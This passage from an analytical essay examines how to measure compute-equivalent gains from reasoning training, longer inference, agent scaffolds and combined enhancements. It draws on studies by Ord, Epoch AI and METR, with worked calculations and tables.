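For the Claude pair, the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking can be partly separated, because 3.7 Sonnet uses the same weights with and without extended thinking. Ho and Berg divided the CEG with extended thinking by the CEG without it, and found that the two effects contributed about equally. The gains multiply, so if the total is 10, each contributes a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

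However, this split credits some of the extra tokens to training. Even without extended thinking, 3.7 Sonnet writes 2 to 3 times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplies its output by another 10 to 20, so 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking writes 20 to 60 times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet.

Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), reworked the same data to correct for this. He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it generated, on a logarithmic axis. The points lie close to a straight line, and 3.5 Sonnet's score is a little below it. That vertical gap is the benefit of the training at an equal number of tokens, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

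| Test | Improvement at equal tokens | Improvement from more tokens | Share from more tokens | How a total CEG of 10 would divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% | 1.5 × 6.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% | 2.4 × 4.2 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% | 1.2 × 8.3 |

The last column converts Ord's points into CEGs, assuming a total CEG of 10 on each test and scores that rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. On those assumptions, the training has a CEG between 1.2 and 2.4 at equal tokens, well below 3.2. If Anthropic also made other improvements to 3.7 Sonnet, the true figures are lower still. Scores near 0% or 100% can't follow a straight line for long, but Ord found that the benefit at equal tokens remains the smaller part of the gain on Mock AIME whichever sigmoid he fits.

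According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, increasing inference compute tenfold often improves performance as much as increasing pretraining compute by a factor of 3 to 10. The reasoning chains in the MATH comparison were up to 30 times as long. By this rough estimate, 30 times the tokens would be worth between 5 and 30 times the pretraining compute, enough to account for most or all of a CEG of 10.

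Ord's split is weak because it depends on where he starts. He measures the effect of training at the old model's short answer length and attributes the rest of the gain to tokens. If we instead gave 3.5 Sonnet 30 times as many tokens and it could do nothing useful with them, the reasoning model would beat it by the full 34 points on MATH at equal inference compute, and we would attribute the whole gain to training. Ord writes that the training taught the model to make productive use of the longer chains. The 28 points he attributes to tokens therefore require both the training and the tokens, and no percentage split between the two is correct. His figures do show that most of the improvement is available only to users who pay for long answers.

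Repeated attempts give some evidence of how much the original model could do with a larger budget. Cheng and colleagues counted the problems that each model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. In most cases, especially in mathematics, RL raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024. The original model could already reach many of the solutions that the RL-trained model found, given enough attempts and some way to recognise a correct one.

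On BoxNet, a task where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, RL raised the share of problems it solved from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. The original model might have solved some of the additional problems with more attempts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, makes the stronger claim that many long software tasks were impossible for models before RL, whatever amount of inference compute they used.

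### Exchanging one kind of compute for the other

A developer can often reach the same result by using more compute either to train a model or to run it. In an example from Epoch AI, a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and another 10²⁶ to run. Running twice as many copies doubles the output and brings the total to 3 × 10²⁶. Doubling the training compute instead could give the same output for the same total, because a better model needs less inference compute for each piece of work. This tradeoff holds only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, before returns diminish on whichever kind of compute is being increased.

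Developers can trade training compute for inference compute in several ways. One is to train a smaller model on more data than the compute-optimal rule recommends, which takes more compute in training but less to generate each token. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes a rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that each such technique saves about one order of magnitude of one kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other.

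More recent data roughly agree. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared models by the number of tokens they needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. The article puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

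Even that probably overstates the difference in inference compute. If both groups had compute-optimal sizes, the models trained with less compute would have about a third as many parameters and would need about a third as much compute per token, so the difference would be a factor of about 4.5. The figures are also averages over the ten best models in each band, which come from different developers and dates.

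The exchange rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. In every period he examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

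The trade also complicates the baseline. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) fits scaling laws that include the compute used to draw repeated answers, and finds that the best choice shifts a long way towards small models trained on much more data. The result still holds after supervised fine-tuning. The plain models in a CEG calculation are supposed to make the best use of their *training* compute, but a developer who plans for heavy inference would not build such models.

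#### Fewer copies on the same chips

A fixed stock of chips can produce roughly a fixed number of tokens a day. If a stock completes 1,000 tasks a day using 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, it would complete only 50 to 100 with extended thinking, which uses 10 to 20 times as many tokens per task. With 3.5 Sonnet, it would complete 2,000 to 3,000, assuming each token took the same compute. Moving from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking therefore cuts the number of copies the chips can run at 3.5 Sonnet's pace by a factor of 20 to 60.

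Running fewer but more capable copies is worse for tasks that 3.5 Sonnet already did well, but better for problems it could never solve, where a few copies that succeed are more useful than thousands that fail. A CEG of 10 doesn't distinguish between these cases. The difference matters for takeoff models because they multiply the quality of AI researchers by how many of them the chips can run.

In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI argues that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. A score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost of that score fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months, equivalent to about 5 a year. If the trend holds, a 20- to 60-fold cost increase would disappear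 within about 1.5 to 2.5 years. Part of the decline comes from cheaper chips, though, and Epoch AI cautions that small distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

The capacity to run AI agents grows more slowly when the model is not also getting smaller or more concise. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that this capacity grew 4.6 times worldwide in a year while raw compute capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. Both trends show how long the extra demand for compute lasts, but neither affects Ord's point about the original step, which did require many more tokens when it happened.

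### Reasoning training catches up with pretraining

Early reasoning models used little compute for their reasoning training. Josh You of Epoch AI collected the public estimates in a 2025 article. DeepSeek-R1's RL stage took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, and cost about $1 million. Reasoning training for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 10²³ FLOP, under 1% of the pretraining compute of its original base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, it took under 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the base model's pretraining compute.

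The last two figures are low partly because the models first learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, respectively. As with any distillation, the student's compute figure excludes the compute used for the teacher.

Even the figures for DeepSeek are uncertain. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL training of R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining. The two estimates cover different models, and one counts chip-hours while the other counts operations. The difference in units makes the gap harder to explain, because RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so its share of chip-hours should be higher than its share of operations. Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, against 15% to 35% for pretraining.

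Growth from this small base was very fast. OpenAI's chart shows o3 with ten times the training compute of o1, which came out four months earlier, and You argues that the chart almost certainly refers to reasoning training. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year. You predicts that at that pace, reasoning training would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year, and that its growth would then slow to about 4 times a year, the rate for training compute overall.

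Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates how much the cheap phase of reasoning training could save a developer. In its illustrative figures, OpenAI could get the same performance by spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on conventional post-training, or $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on reasoning training. This treats the CEG of about 10 as a tenfold cut in pretraining spending, which is valid only if the gain is the same at every scale. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, in which RL helped better-pretrained models more, suggest that the saving is smaller.

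At least one developer reached the limit on schedule. xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with RL "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 chips. According to the marketing firm Digital Applied, Cursor, a smaller company that makes a coding tool, exceeded the limit by using more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model.

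*Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that Cursor's model began to get most of its training problems right, so the company had to find and generate harder ones. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute.

The largest developers do not publish how they split compute between pretraining and RL, so outsiders cannot check whether growth in their reasoning training slowed as You predicted. But reasoning training cannot grow faster than their total compute for long. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI.

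The change in the scale of RL alters what a CEG measures. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord calculates how a tenfold increase in RL compute affects total training compute. When RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, the total rises from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute, an increase of 9%. When RL starts equal to pretraining, the total rises from 2 to 11 times pretraining compute, a factor of 5.5. In the first case, the CEG treats nearly all of the improvement as if it required no extra compute, although the developer used ten times as much compute for RL.

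### More RL or better RL

Ord also estimates how much the extra RL compute improves performance, using the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, the score on the AIME mathematics competition rises from roughly 20% to 80% with about 100 times more inference compute. In the other, it rises from 33% to 66% with about 100 times more RL compute. The second slope is about half the first, so Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more RL compute.

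Without rounding, those readings give a figure closer to 4,000. A later chart for o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, which gives about 7,000. So the rounding is fair, but OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and a small error in reading a slope can greatly change the result because the slope is used to calculate an exponent.

Ord also treats 1,000 times more inference as equivalent to 100 times more training. Together, the two rates imply that a tenfold increase in RL is worth about 2.2 times the pretraining compute. The net gain is that figure divided by the increase in total training compute. When RL was 1% of pretraining, the net gain was 2.2 / 1.09, or about 2. When the two are equal, it is 2.2 / 5.5, or 0.4, and the developer would do better to spend the compute on pretraining, if it still has enough data.

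Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 claims that, with the new techniques, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. By Ord's rates, it would be worth only a 1.4-fold increase in pretraining compute. With so few public data points, either estimate could be right. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that the data on RL scaling are thin, but gives more weight than he does to algorithmic progress, which can make the scaling curve substantially steeper. It argues that better methods have probably done this since o1 and o3, and that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a small part of the cost.

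Khatri and colleagues offer the best public evidence on this, because they varied the recipe and the compute separately. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on RL runs, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems, and fitted each run with

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of held-out problems solved after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. For the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

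Two kinds of software improvement show up in this formula. The first kind mainly affects B or C_mid and has a finite CEG in RL compute. With the ceiling held fixed, the paper's full recipe had a B of 2.01, and a version with a different loss function had 1.77. Going from half of the total gain to 90% of it takes 3.0 times the compute with the full recipe and 3.5 times with the other version.

Other changes raise the ceiling, A. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The old version could not score 0.55 with any amount of RL compute, so the fix's CEG, measured in RL compute, is undefined at that score. The fix made little difference once the rest of the recipe was in place, so its value depends on what else the developer has already done.

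In these results, Ord's straight line overestimates the gain from more compute within one recipe, because the curve flattens. With a B of 2.01, the formula gives about 99% of the available gain at ten times C_mid. The line underestimates the gain across recipes, because better methods raise the ceiling. The results give some support to his claim that RL's gains come largely from longer answers, since raising the maximum length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. Pretraining also matters, as a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute.

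All of this is for held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, and below frontier scale. Cheng and colleagues fitted similar curves in 2026 and found that how well the curves predict later training depends on the mix of training data and the subject tested.

### Reporting the gain at equal inference cost

A CEG for a reasoning model should hold inference compute equal on both sides. If I is the inference compute allowed for each task, the rule is

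CEG(I) = f_I⁻¹(P(I)) / C

P(I) is the reasoning model's score when its compute or cost per task is limited to I. The curve f_I gives the scores of plain models under the same limit, used in whatever way gives them the best score, such as taking the majority answer from many attempts. C is the reasoning model's total training compute, including its reasoning training. The limit has to be on compute or cost rather than tokens because a larger model's tokens cost more. In the FrontierMath example, the number of tokens fell by a factor of nearly nine, but cost fell by a factor of only about three.

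One value of I is not enough, because Ord's split shows that the answer changes with the budget. A report should give the CEG at both the plain model's usual budget and the reasoning model's. For MATH, using Ord's figures and an assumed total of 10, the CEG is about 1.5 when both models use the short budget. When both use 30 times as many tokens, it is 10 if the plain model gets nothing from the extra compute, or about 5 if majority voting gives the plain model a gain of 2.1, as Fang and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B on a different test. A fair summary would give about 1.5 for the short budget and 5 to 10 for the long one, and note that reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

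Comparing two reasoning models also requires knowing how much RL compute each used. RL compute rose tenfold between o1 and o3, and a compute-equivalent gain that leaves this out counts the extra compute as software progress. Where the developer has published a curve of scores against RL compute for the older model, the newer model's score should be compared with the score on that curve at the newer model's RL compute, which isolates the effect of the better method.

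## Measuring scaffolds and tools when the bare model cannot do the task

A bare model only produces text. It can write a command that would restart a server, but another program has to run the command and return the result. A bare model therefore scores zero on a server-repair task, whether it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP or 10³⁰. Since there is no training compute C′ at which it would match even a poor agent's score, the CEG is undefined.

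Calling such a gain infinite would be a mistake, because any scaffold that ran commands at all, good or bad, would get the same figure. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues give no CEG for many of the scaffolds in their survey. One of these is Voyager, which plays Minecraft by writing small programs and saving them for reuse. Another plans chemical syntheses and sends instructions to a laboratory robot.

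### Changing the baseline

When the bare model cannot do a task, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks or finding tasks that the bare model can also attempt. With more recent data, researchers can also measure how much a scaffold increases the length of the tasks a model can complete, then convert that increase into compute.

To compare scaffolds, a researcher gives every model the same minimal scaffold, such as a loop that runs one command at a time, and fits the usual curve to those scores. The CEG of a better scaffold is then its gain over the minimal one, but the gain over a bare model remains undefined.

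An experiment by METR (2024), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, has most of the data for such a calculation. METR ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, system administration and web research. With the same basic scaffold, the raw pretrained model succeeded on 5% of tasks and the June 2023 release on 30%. METR then improved the scaffold by adding tools for browsing and file editing, and by having a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, choose the best of eight candidate actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

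METR describes the gain from OpenAI's post-training, 26 points before rounding, as comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. If so, OpenAI's post-training had a CEG of roughly 10 on these tasks, and METR's scaffold improvements had a CEG of 10^(8/26), or about 2. Both estimates are rough. METR spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, which inflates the gain from post-training. It also designed its scaffolds mainly for GPT-4, which probably widened the gap between the two models and made both CEGs too small. Each score also has an error of 6 points, so the true CEG of the scaffold improvements could easily be 1.

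Flat curves are as much of a problem here as for other enhancements. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, when they all used one standard scaffold. A scaffold that adds five points would therefore move the weakest of the six past the strongest. The paper also reports that the same model's score varied by more than 4.9 points between scaffolds.

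### LATS on two tests

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) is a scaffold that treats a task as a tree of possible actions. The model proposes several next steps, tries them, rates the results, reflects on its failures and returns to the most promising branch. Davidson and colleagues calculated its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on two tests and got very different values.

HumanEval is a set of short programming problems that only require writing a function, so a bare model can attempt them and provide a baseline. GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 prompted with a few worked examples. Common estimates put training compute at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, so the CEG of LATS is more than 10.

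LATS used about 80 times the inference compute because it generated five candidates at each of eight levels and called the model twice for each candidate. GPT-4 had no comparable budget. If both models had compute-optimal sizes, each GPT-4 token would take about three times the compute of a GPT-3.5 token, and the same budget would allow GPT-4 about 25 attempts. Testing each of those attempts could well have reversed the result.

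On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require facts from several articles, Davidson and colleagues compared LATS with ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. ReAct scored 32 and LATS 71, a difference of 39 points. In another paper's results, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points. If ten times the compute adds 15 points, then

CEG = 10^(39/15) ≈ 400

This figure is unreliable. The slope comes from only two models, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. The calculation then extends that line over 2.6 orders of magnitude of compute, although the two models are only one order apart. The compute ratio between them is also a guess, and the calculation magnifies any error in it. The CEG would be about 66 if GPT-4 took 5 times the compute of GPT-3.5, and about 2,400 if it took 20 times.

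The calculation also mixes two baselines. The 39 points are a gain over ReAct, but the 15-point slope comes from models that answered directly, with no scaffold. Larger models may make better use of ReAct, which would make its curve steeper and the CEG smaller. At 25 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the CEG would be 36. The data support a much weaker claim than a CEG of 400: LATS improved on ReAct by more than GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 without a scaffold.

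Neither result carries over easily to other agent tasks. METR left LATS out of its comparison because LATS assumes the agent can submit several answers and get feedback on each, which METR's tasks do not allow.

### From task length to compute

Stronger models can complete longer agent tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model would complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert takes. This horizon can be measured without a bare model, since every agent has some horizon.

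To turn a longer horizon into a CEG, we need to know how the horizon grows with training compute when nothing else changes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated this from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same training methods. On logarithmic axes the points lie close to a line with a slope of about 0.454, so the horizon grows as compute to the power 0.454. Inverting this gives

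CEG = (horizon with the new scaffold / horizon with the old one)^(1/0.454)

The exponent is about 2.2, so a scaffold that doubles the horizon has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 4.6, and one that lengthens it by 50% has a CEG of 2.4.

A single slope fits the data well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but most of the horizons used to fit it are estimates from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues measured only the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, and less carefully than METR usually does. The trend also flattens slightly at the highest levels of compute. If the slope for today's largest models were 0.3, doubling the horizon would be equivalent to using 10 times the compute instead of 4.6 times.

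METR (2026) used time horizons to compare scaffolds directly. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and in ReAct, a very simple scaffold. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a general METR scaffold that has copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step. METR then randomly resampled its data many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the best estimate of Claude Code's CEG over ReAct is about 1.

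The companies designed Claude Code and Codex mainly for use with a person who checks in on the work, and the models' behavior in the tests reflected this. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help to a nonexistent user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a plan that had turned out badly. A lack of tokens was probably not the reason, since quadrupling the budget for Claude Code barely changed its horizon. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might suit Codex better, but doubts that it would more than double the horizon. Even a doubling would be a CEG of 4.6 by the conversion above, so a seemingly modest difference in task length can correspond to a large difference in compute.

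The same arithmetic makes the conversion very unreliable for the newest models. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours for that model when it counted attempts with certain flagged behaviour as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR regards neither figure as robust. Converted into compute, the choice of scoring rule would change the estimate by a factor of about 1,000. Even under the standard rule, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, a factor of nearly 100 in compute, which would hide any plausible scaffold gain.

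### Scaffolds fitted to one benchmark

A general scaffold supplies tools that are useful for many tasks, such as a command line or a file editor. Other scaffolds contain knowledge of one particular test. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, for example, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong "builder" models to write scaffolds for a weaker target model, usually OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The test had 3,900 questions from four benchmarks about what characters in a story believe or want. Each builder received 195 sample questions with answers. It could not retrain the target, but it wrote prompts and code around it and revised them after looking at the errors.

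| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini without a scaffold | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4 without a scaffold | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with scaffolds it built itself | 65.6% and 70.6%, in two coding environments |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of all 57 scaffolded runs | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best run (scaffold by GPT-5.5) | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold designed by people | 93.9% |

A bare model can answer these questions, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is defined. It is larger than the ratio of GPT-5.4's training compute to GPT-5.4-mini's, which OpenAI does not disclose.

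The self-built scaffolds matter for measuring software progress because a scaffold built by GPT-5.5 transfers some of GPT-5.5's ability to the smaller model, much as distillation does. GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 to 22 points with a scaffold it built itself, compared with an average of 39 when GPT-5.5 was the builder. It could therefore get about half of the larger gain without a stronger model, although it did have the labelled examples to learn from.

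Much of the improvement came from code and fixed rules rather than the target model. They answered 86% of the questions in the best run and practically all of them in another run, which scored 87.9%. The second scaffold would have scored about the same with any model attached, so its CEG measures a program for solving these four benchmarks, not an improvement in GPT-5.4-mini. Qian and colleagues argue that finding the regularities behind such rules is a legitimate skill in the builder. That is fair when testing the builder, but a forecaster wants to know what the target model can now do on other tasks.

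Comparing scores on the sample questions with scores on the full test, the usual check for overfitting, would not have revealed this. The sample scores were only 2 points higher on average. The builders had fitted the scaffold to the way the benchmarks generate questions, rather than just the answers they had seen, and the hidden questions came from the same generators. Researchers can detect this kind of overfitting by testing the scaffold on a different benchmark for the same skill, or by checking whether a much weaker model does nearly as well in the same scaffold.

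The distinction is less clear for coding agents. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added components one at a time to a minimal scaffold and tested them on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a whole program by observing how the original behaves. General file tools added 4.6 points for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. Helper agents with roles suited to the benchmark, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 points. Helper agents with generic software roles lowered the score. Hu and colleagues did not test the specialised helpers on another benchmark, so we do not know how much of the 5.9-point gain would carry over.

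In a 2026 analysis of public leaderboard data, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared general and specialised scaffolds across several benchmarks. Most of the specialised scaffolds raised accuracy, and in the strongest cases they matched the general scaffold's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. This saving is in inference cost, so it is not a CEG. It was also measured against one particular general scaffold, in which the model acts by writing Python code, and a better general scaffold would reduce it. The researchers warn that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted.

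### Whether stronger models gain more

In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the weaker model gained more from the same five builders. GPT-5.4-mini improved by 26 points on average, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 76%, improved by 11. Gemini got worse in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, usually where it had already been doing well.

Percentage points exaggerate this contrast, because a model at 76% has less room to improve. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues account for such limits by using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. GPT-5.4-mini's gain is about 1.5 times Gemini's in log-odds, compared with 2.4 times in percentage points.

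In coding, whether stronger models gain more from a fuller scaffold depends on the task. Hu and colleagues ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and in OpenCode, a full commercial-style product. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest, while among the DeepSeek models, the middle ones gained most. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode, which added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

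A complicated scaffold may require abilities that a weak model lacks. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), the same model both proposed and reviewed each action. Compared with an automatically optimised scaffold without the reviewer, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 1 point but lowered a small Qwen model's by 12. The Qwen model replaced two-thirds of the steps it reviewed, and these changes did more harm than good. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on five models and found that the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold. According to *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), the result was the opposite, and the most capable model gained the most on the harder questions.

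Gains from a scaffold are probably small for models too weak to use it, rise once models can use it, and fall again as they learn to do the task without it. On short repairs, the gains are already falling for the best models, but on long open-ended projects these models have only recently become able to use scaffolds well enough to benefit. AI research looks more like the long projects, which is a reason not to assume that scaffolds will stop mattering there.

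This evidence does not settle whether the *CEG* rises or falls with scale. In leaderboard results that Hu and colleagues collected for SWE-bench Verified, the OpenHands scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 52.8% to 66.4%, a gain of 13.6 points, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 64.9% in the minimal scaffold to 70.4%, a gain of 5.5 points. The second gain was less than half the first, but both were large enough to lift the model above the next one up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with OpenHands beat Claude 4 Sonnet in the minimal scaffold, and Claude 4 Sonnet with OpenHands beat the larger Claude 4 Opus (67.6%).

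### When training absorbs the scaffold

Early scaffolds had to show a model how to format an action and remind it of its goal. Developers now train models to do this without help, and Hu and colleagues suggest that such training explains the shrinking gains on software repair, which has had much attention from the industry. They could not check this because they did not have the developers' training data.

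Once training gives the model the skill that a scaffold used to provide, the scaffold's CEG falls towards 1, although the whole system performs no worse. Suppose a planning scaffold has a gain of 5, and the developer then trains the model until it plans equally well on its own. The training now has a gain of 5 and the scaffold a gain of 1. A forecaster who multiplies the scaffold's old figure by the training's new one gets a total of 25, when the correct total is 5. A report of a scaffold's CEG should therefore give the date and name the model, because the figure is no longer valid once the model changes.

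Training can also make a model depend on a particular scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may train Claude inside Claude Code, and note that the two together did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. If so, moving Claude to a minimal scaffold removes something it was trained to use, and the drop in its score overstates how much Claude Code would help a model without that training. The effect cannot be very general, because METR saw no such advantage on its own tasks, and *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that the best scaffold for Claude changes from one benchmark to another. To separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of training inside it, a developer would have to train one copy of a model inside the scaffold and another outside it, then test both copies with and without the scaffold.

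## Whether gains multiply with each other and with pretraining efficiency

Forecasters usually assume that separate gains multiply, so they count two enhancements that are each worth 3 times the training compute as worth 9 times together. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, effective compute from pretraining grows more than tenfold a year, and a further factor of 3 for post-training enhancements raises this to more than thirtyfold.

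Multiplying gains is the same as adding their logarithms:

log G(A and B) = log G(A) + log G(B)

This holds if B is worth the same factor to a model that already has A as it is to a plain model. An interaction term, I, covers the cases where it isn't:

log G(A and B) = log G(A) + log G(B) + I

I is negative when the two enhancements overlap, and positive when each makes the other more useful.

Suppose scores on a test rise by 14.3 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a gain of 3 corresponds to 6.8 points. If a calculator adds 6.8 points by fixing arithmetic errors and a search engine adds 6.8 by fixing factual ones, together they add 13.6 points, a gain of 9. If the second tool were instead a Python interpreter that also adds 6.8 points alone, but mostly on the same arithmetic questions as the calculator, the two together might add 10 points, a gain of 5. The interaction term I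 would then be log₁₀(5/9), or about −0.26. If the two tools fixed exactly the same questions, their combined gain would be only 3.

### AlphaCode's six steps

AlphaCode is a 2022 system for programming contests. In the setting Davidson and colleagues describe, it writes 1,000 candidate programs for each problem, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and submits ten of the rest. Its developers added six enhancements to a 1-billion-parameter model, each on top of the previous ones.

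| Enhancement added | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | |
| Extra training objective (filling in hidden words) | 6.6% | −0.1 |
| Tempering | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| Tags and ratings for each problem | 6.8% | −0.9 |
| Value conditioning (labelling solutions as right or wrong) | 10.6% | +3.8 |
| GOLD, a method related to reinforcement learning | 12.4% | +1.8 |
| Clustering (submitting one program from each of the ten largest groups that behave alike) | 12.2% | −0.2 |

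Three of the six steps added nothing. They may have been useless, or they may have overlapped with earlier steps, and we can't tell which from a single ordering. Clustering might have looked valuable if the developers had added it first.

With all six enhancements, a 300-million-parameter model solved 7.5% of the problems. The plain 1-billion-parameter model solved 6.7% and took about 6.5 times as much compute to train, so the combined gain is more than 6. The two enhanced models' scores rise by about 5.8 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. On that trend, an enhanced model would match the plain model's 6.7% with about a ninth of its compute, which puts the combined gain at roughly 9.

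This sequence cannot test whether gains multiply, because when each gain is measured on top of the previous ones, their product always equals the total, however much the enhancements overlap. It does show that a survey of successful techniques could overstate the total gain, since multiplying only the three steps that helped would give about 14 instead of 9.

AlphaCode's developers also tried generating a million candidates instead of 1,000. With the six enhancements in place, this let the 300-million-parameter model beat a 9-billion-parameter one that had used about 100 times the training compute. The larger model also had the enhancements. Multiplying 100 by their gain of 6 to get a gain of 600 over a plain model is therefore valid only if they help as much at 9 billion parameters as they do in the much smaller models that the figure of 6 comes from.

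### Minerva with majority voting

The largest combined gain in the 2023 survey comes from fine-tuning PaLM to produce Minerva and using majority voting to choose among many answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain with and without voting by fitting a straight line to the plain PaLM scores. The last column below shows the ratio of the two estimates.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and voting | Factor added by voting |
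|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | about 700 |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |

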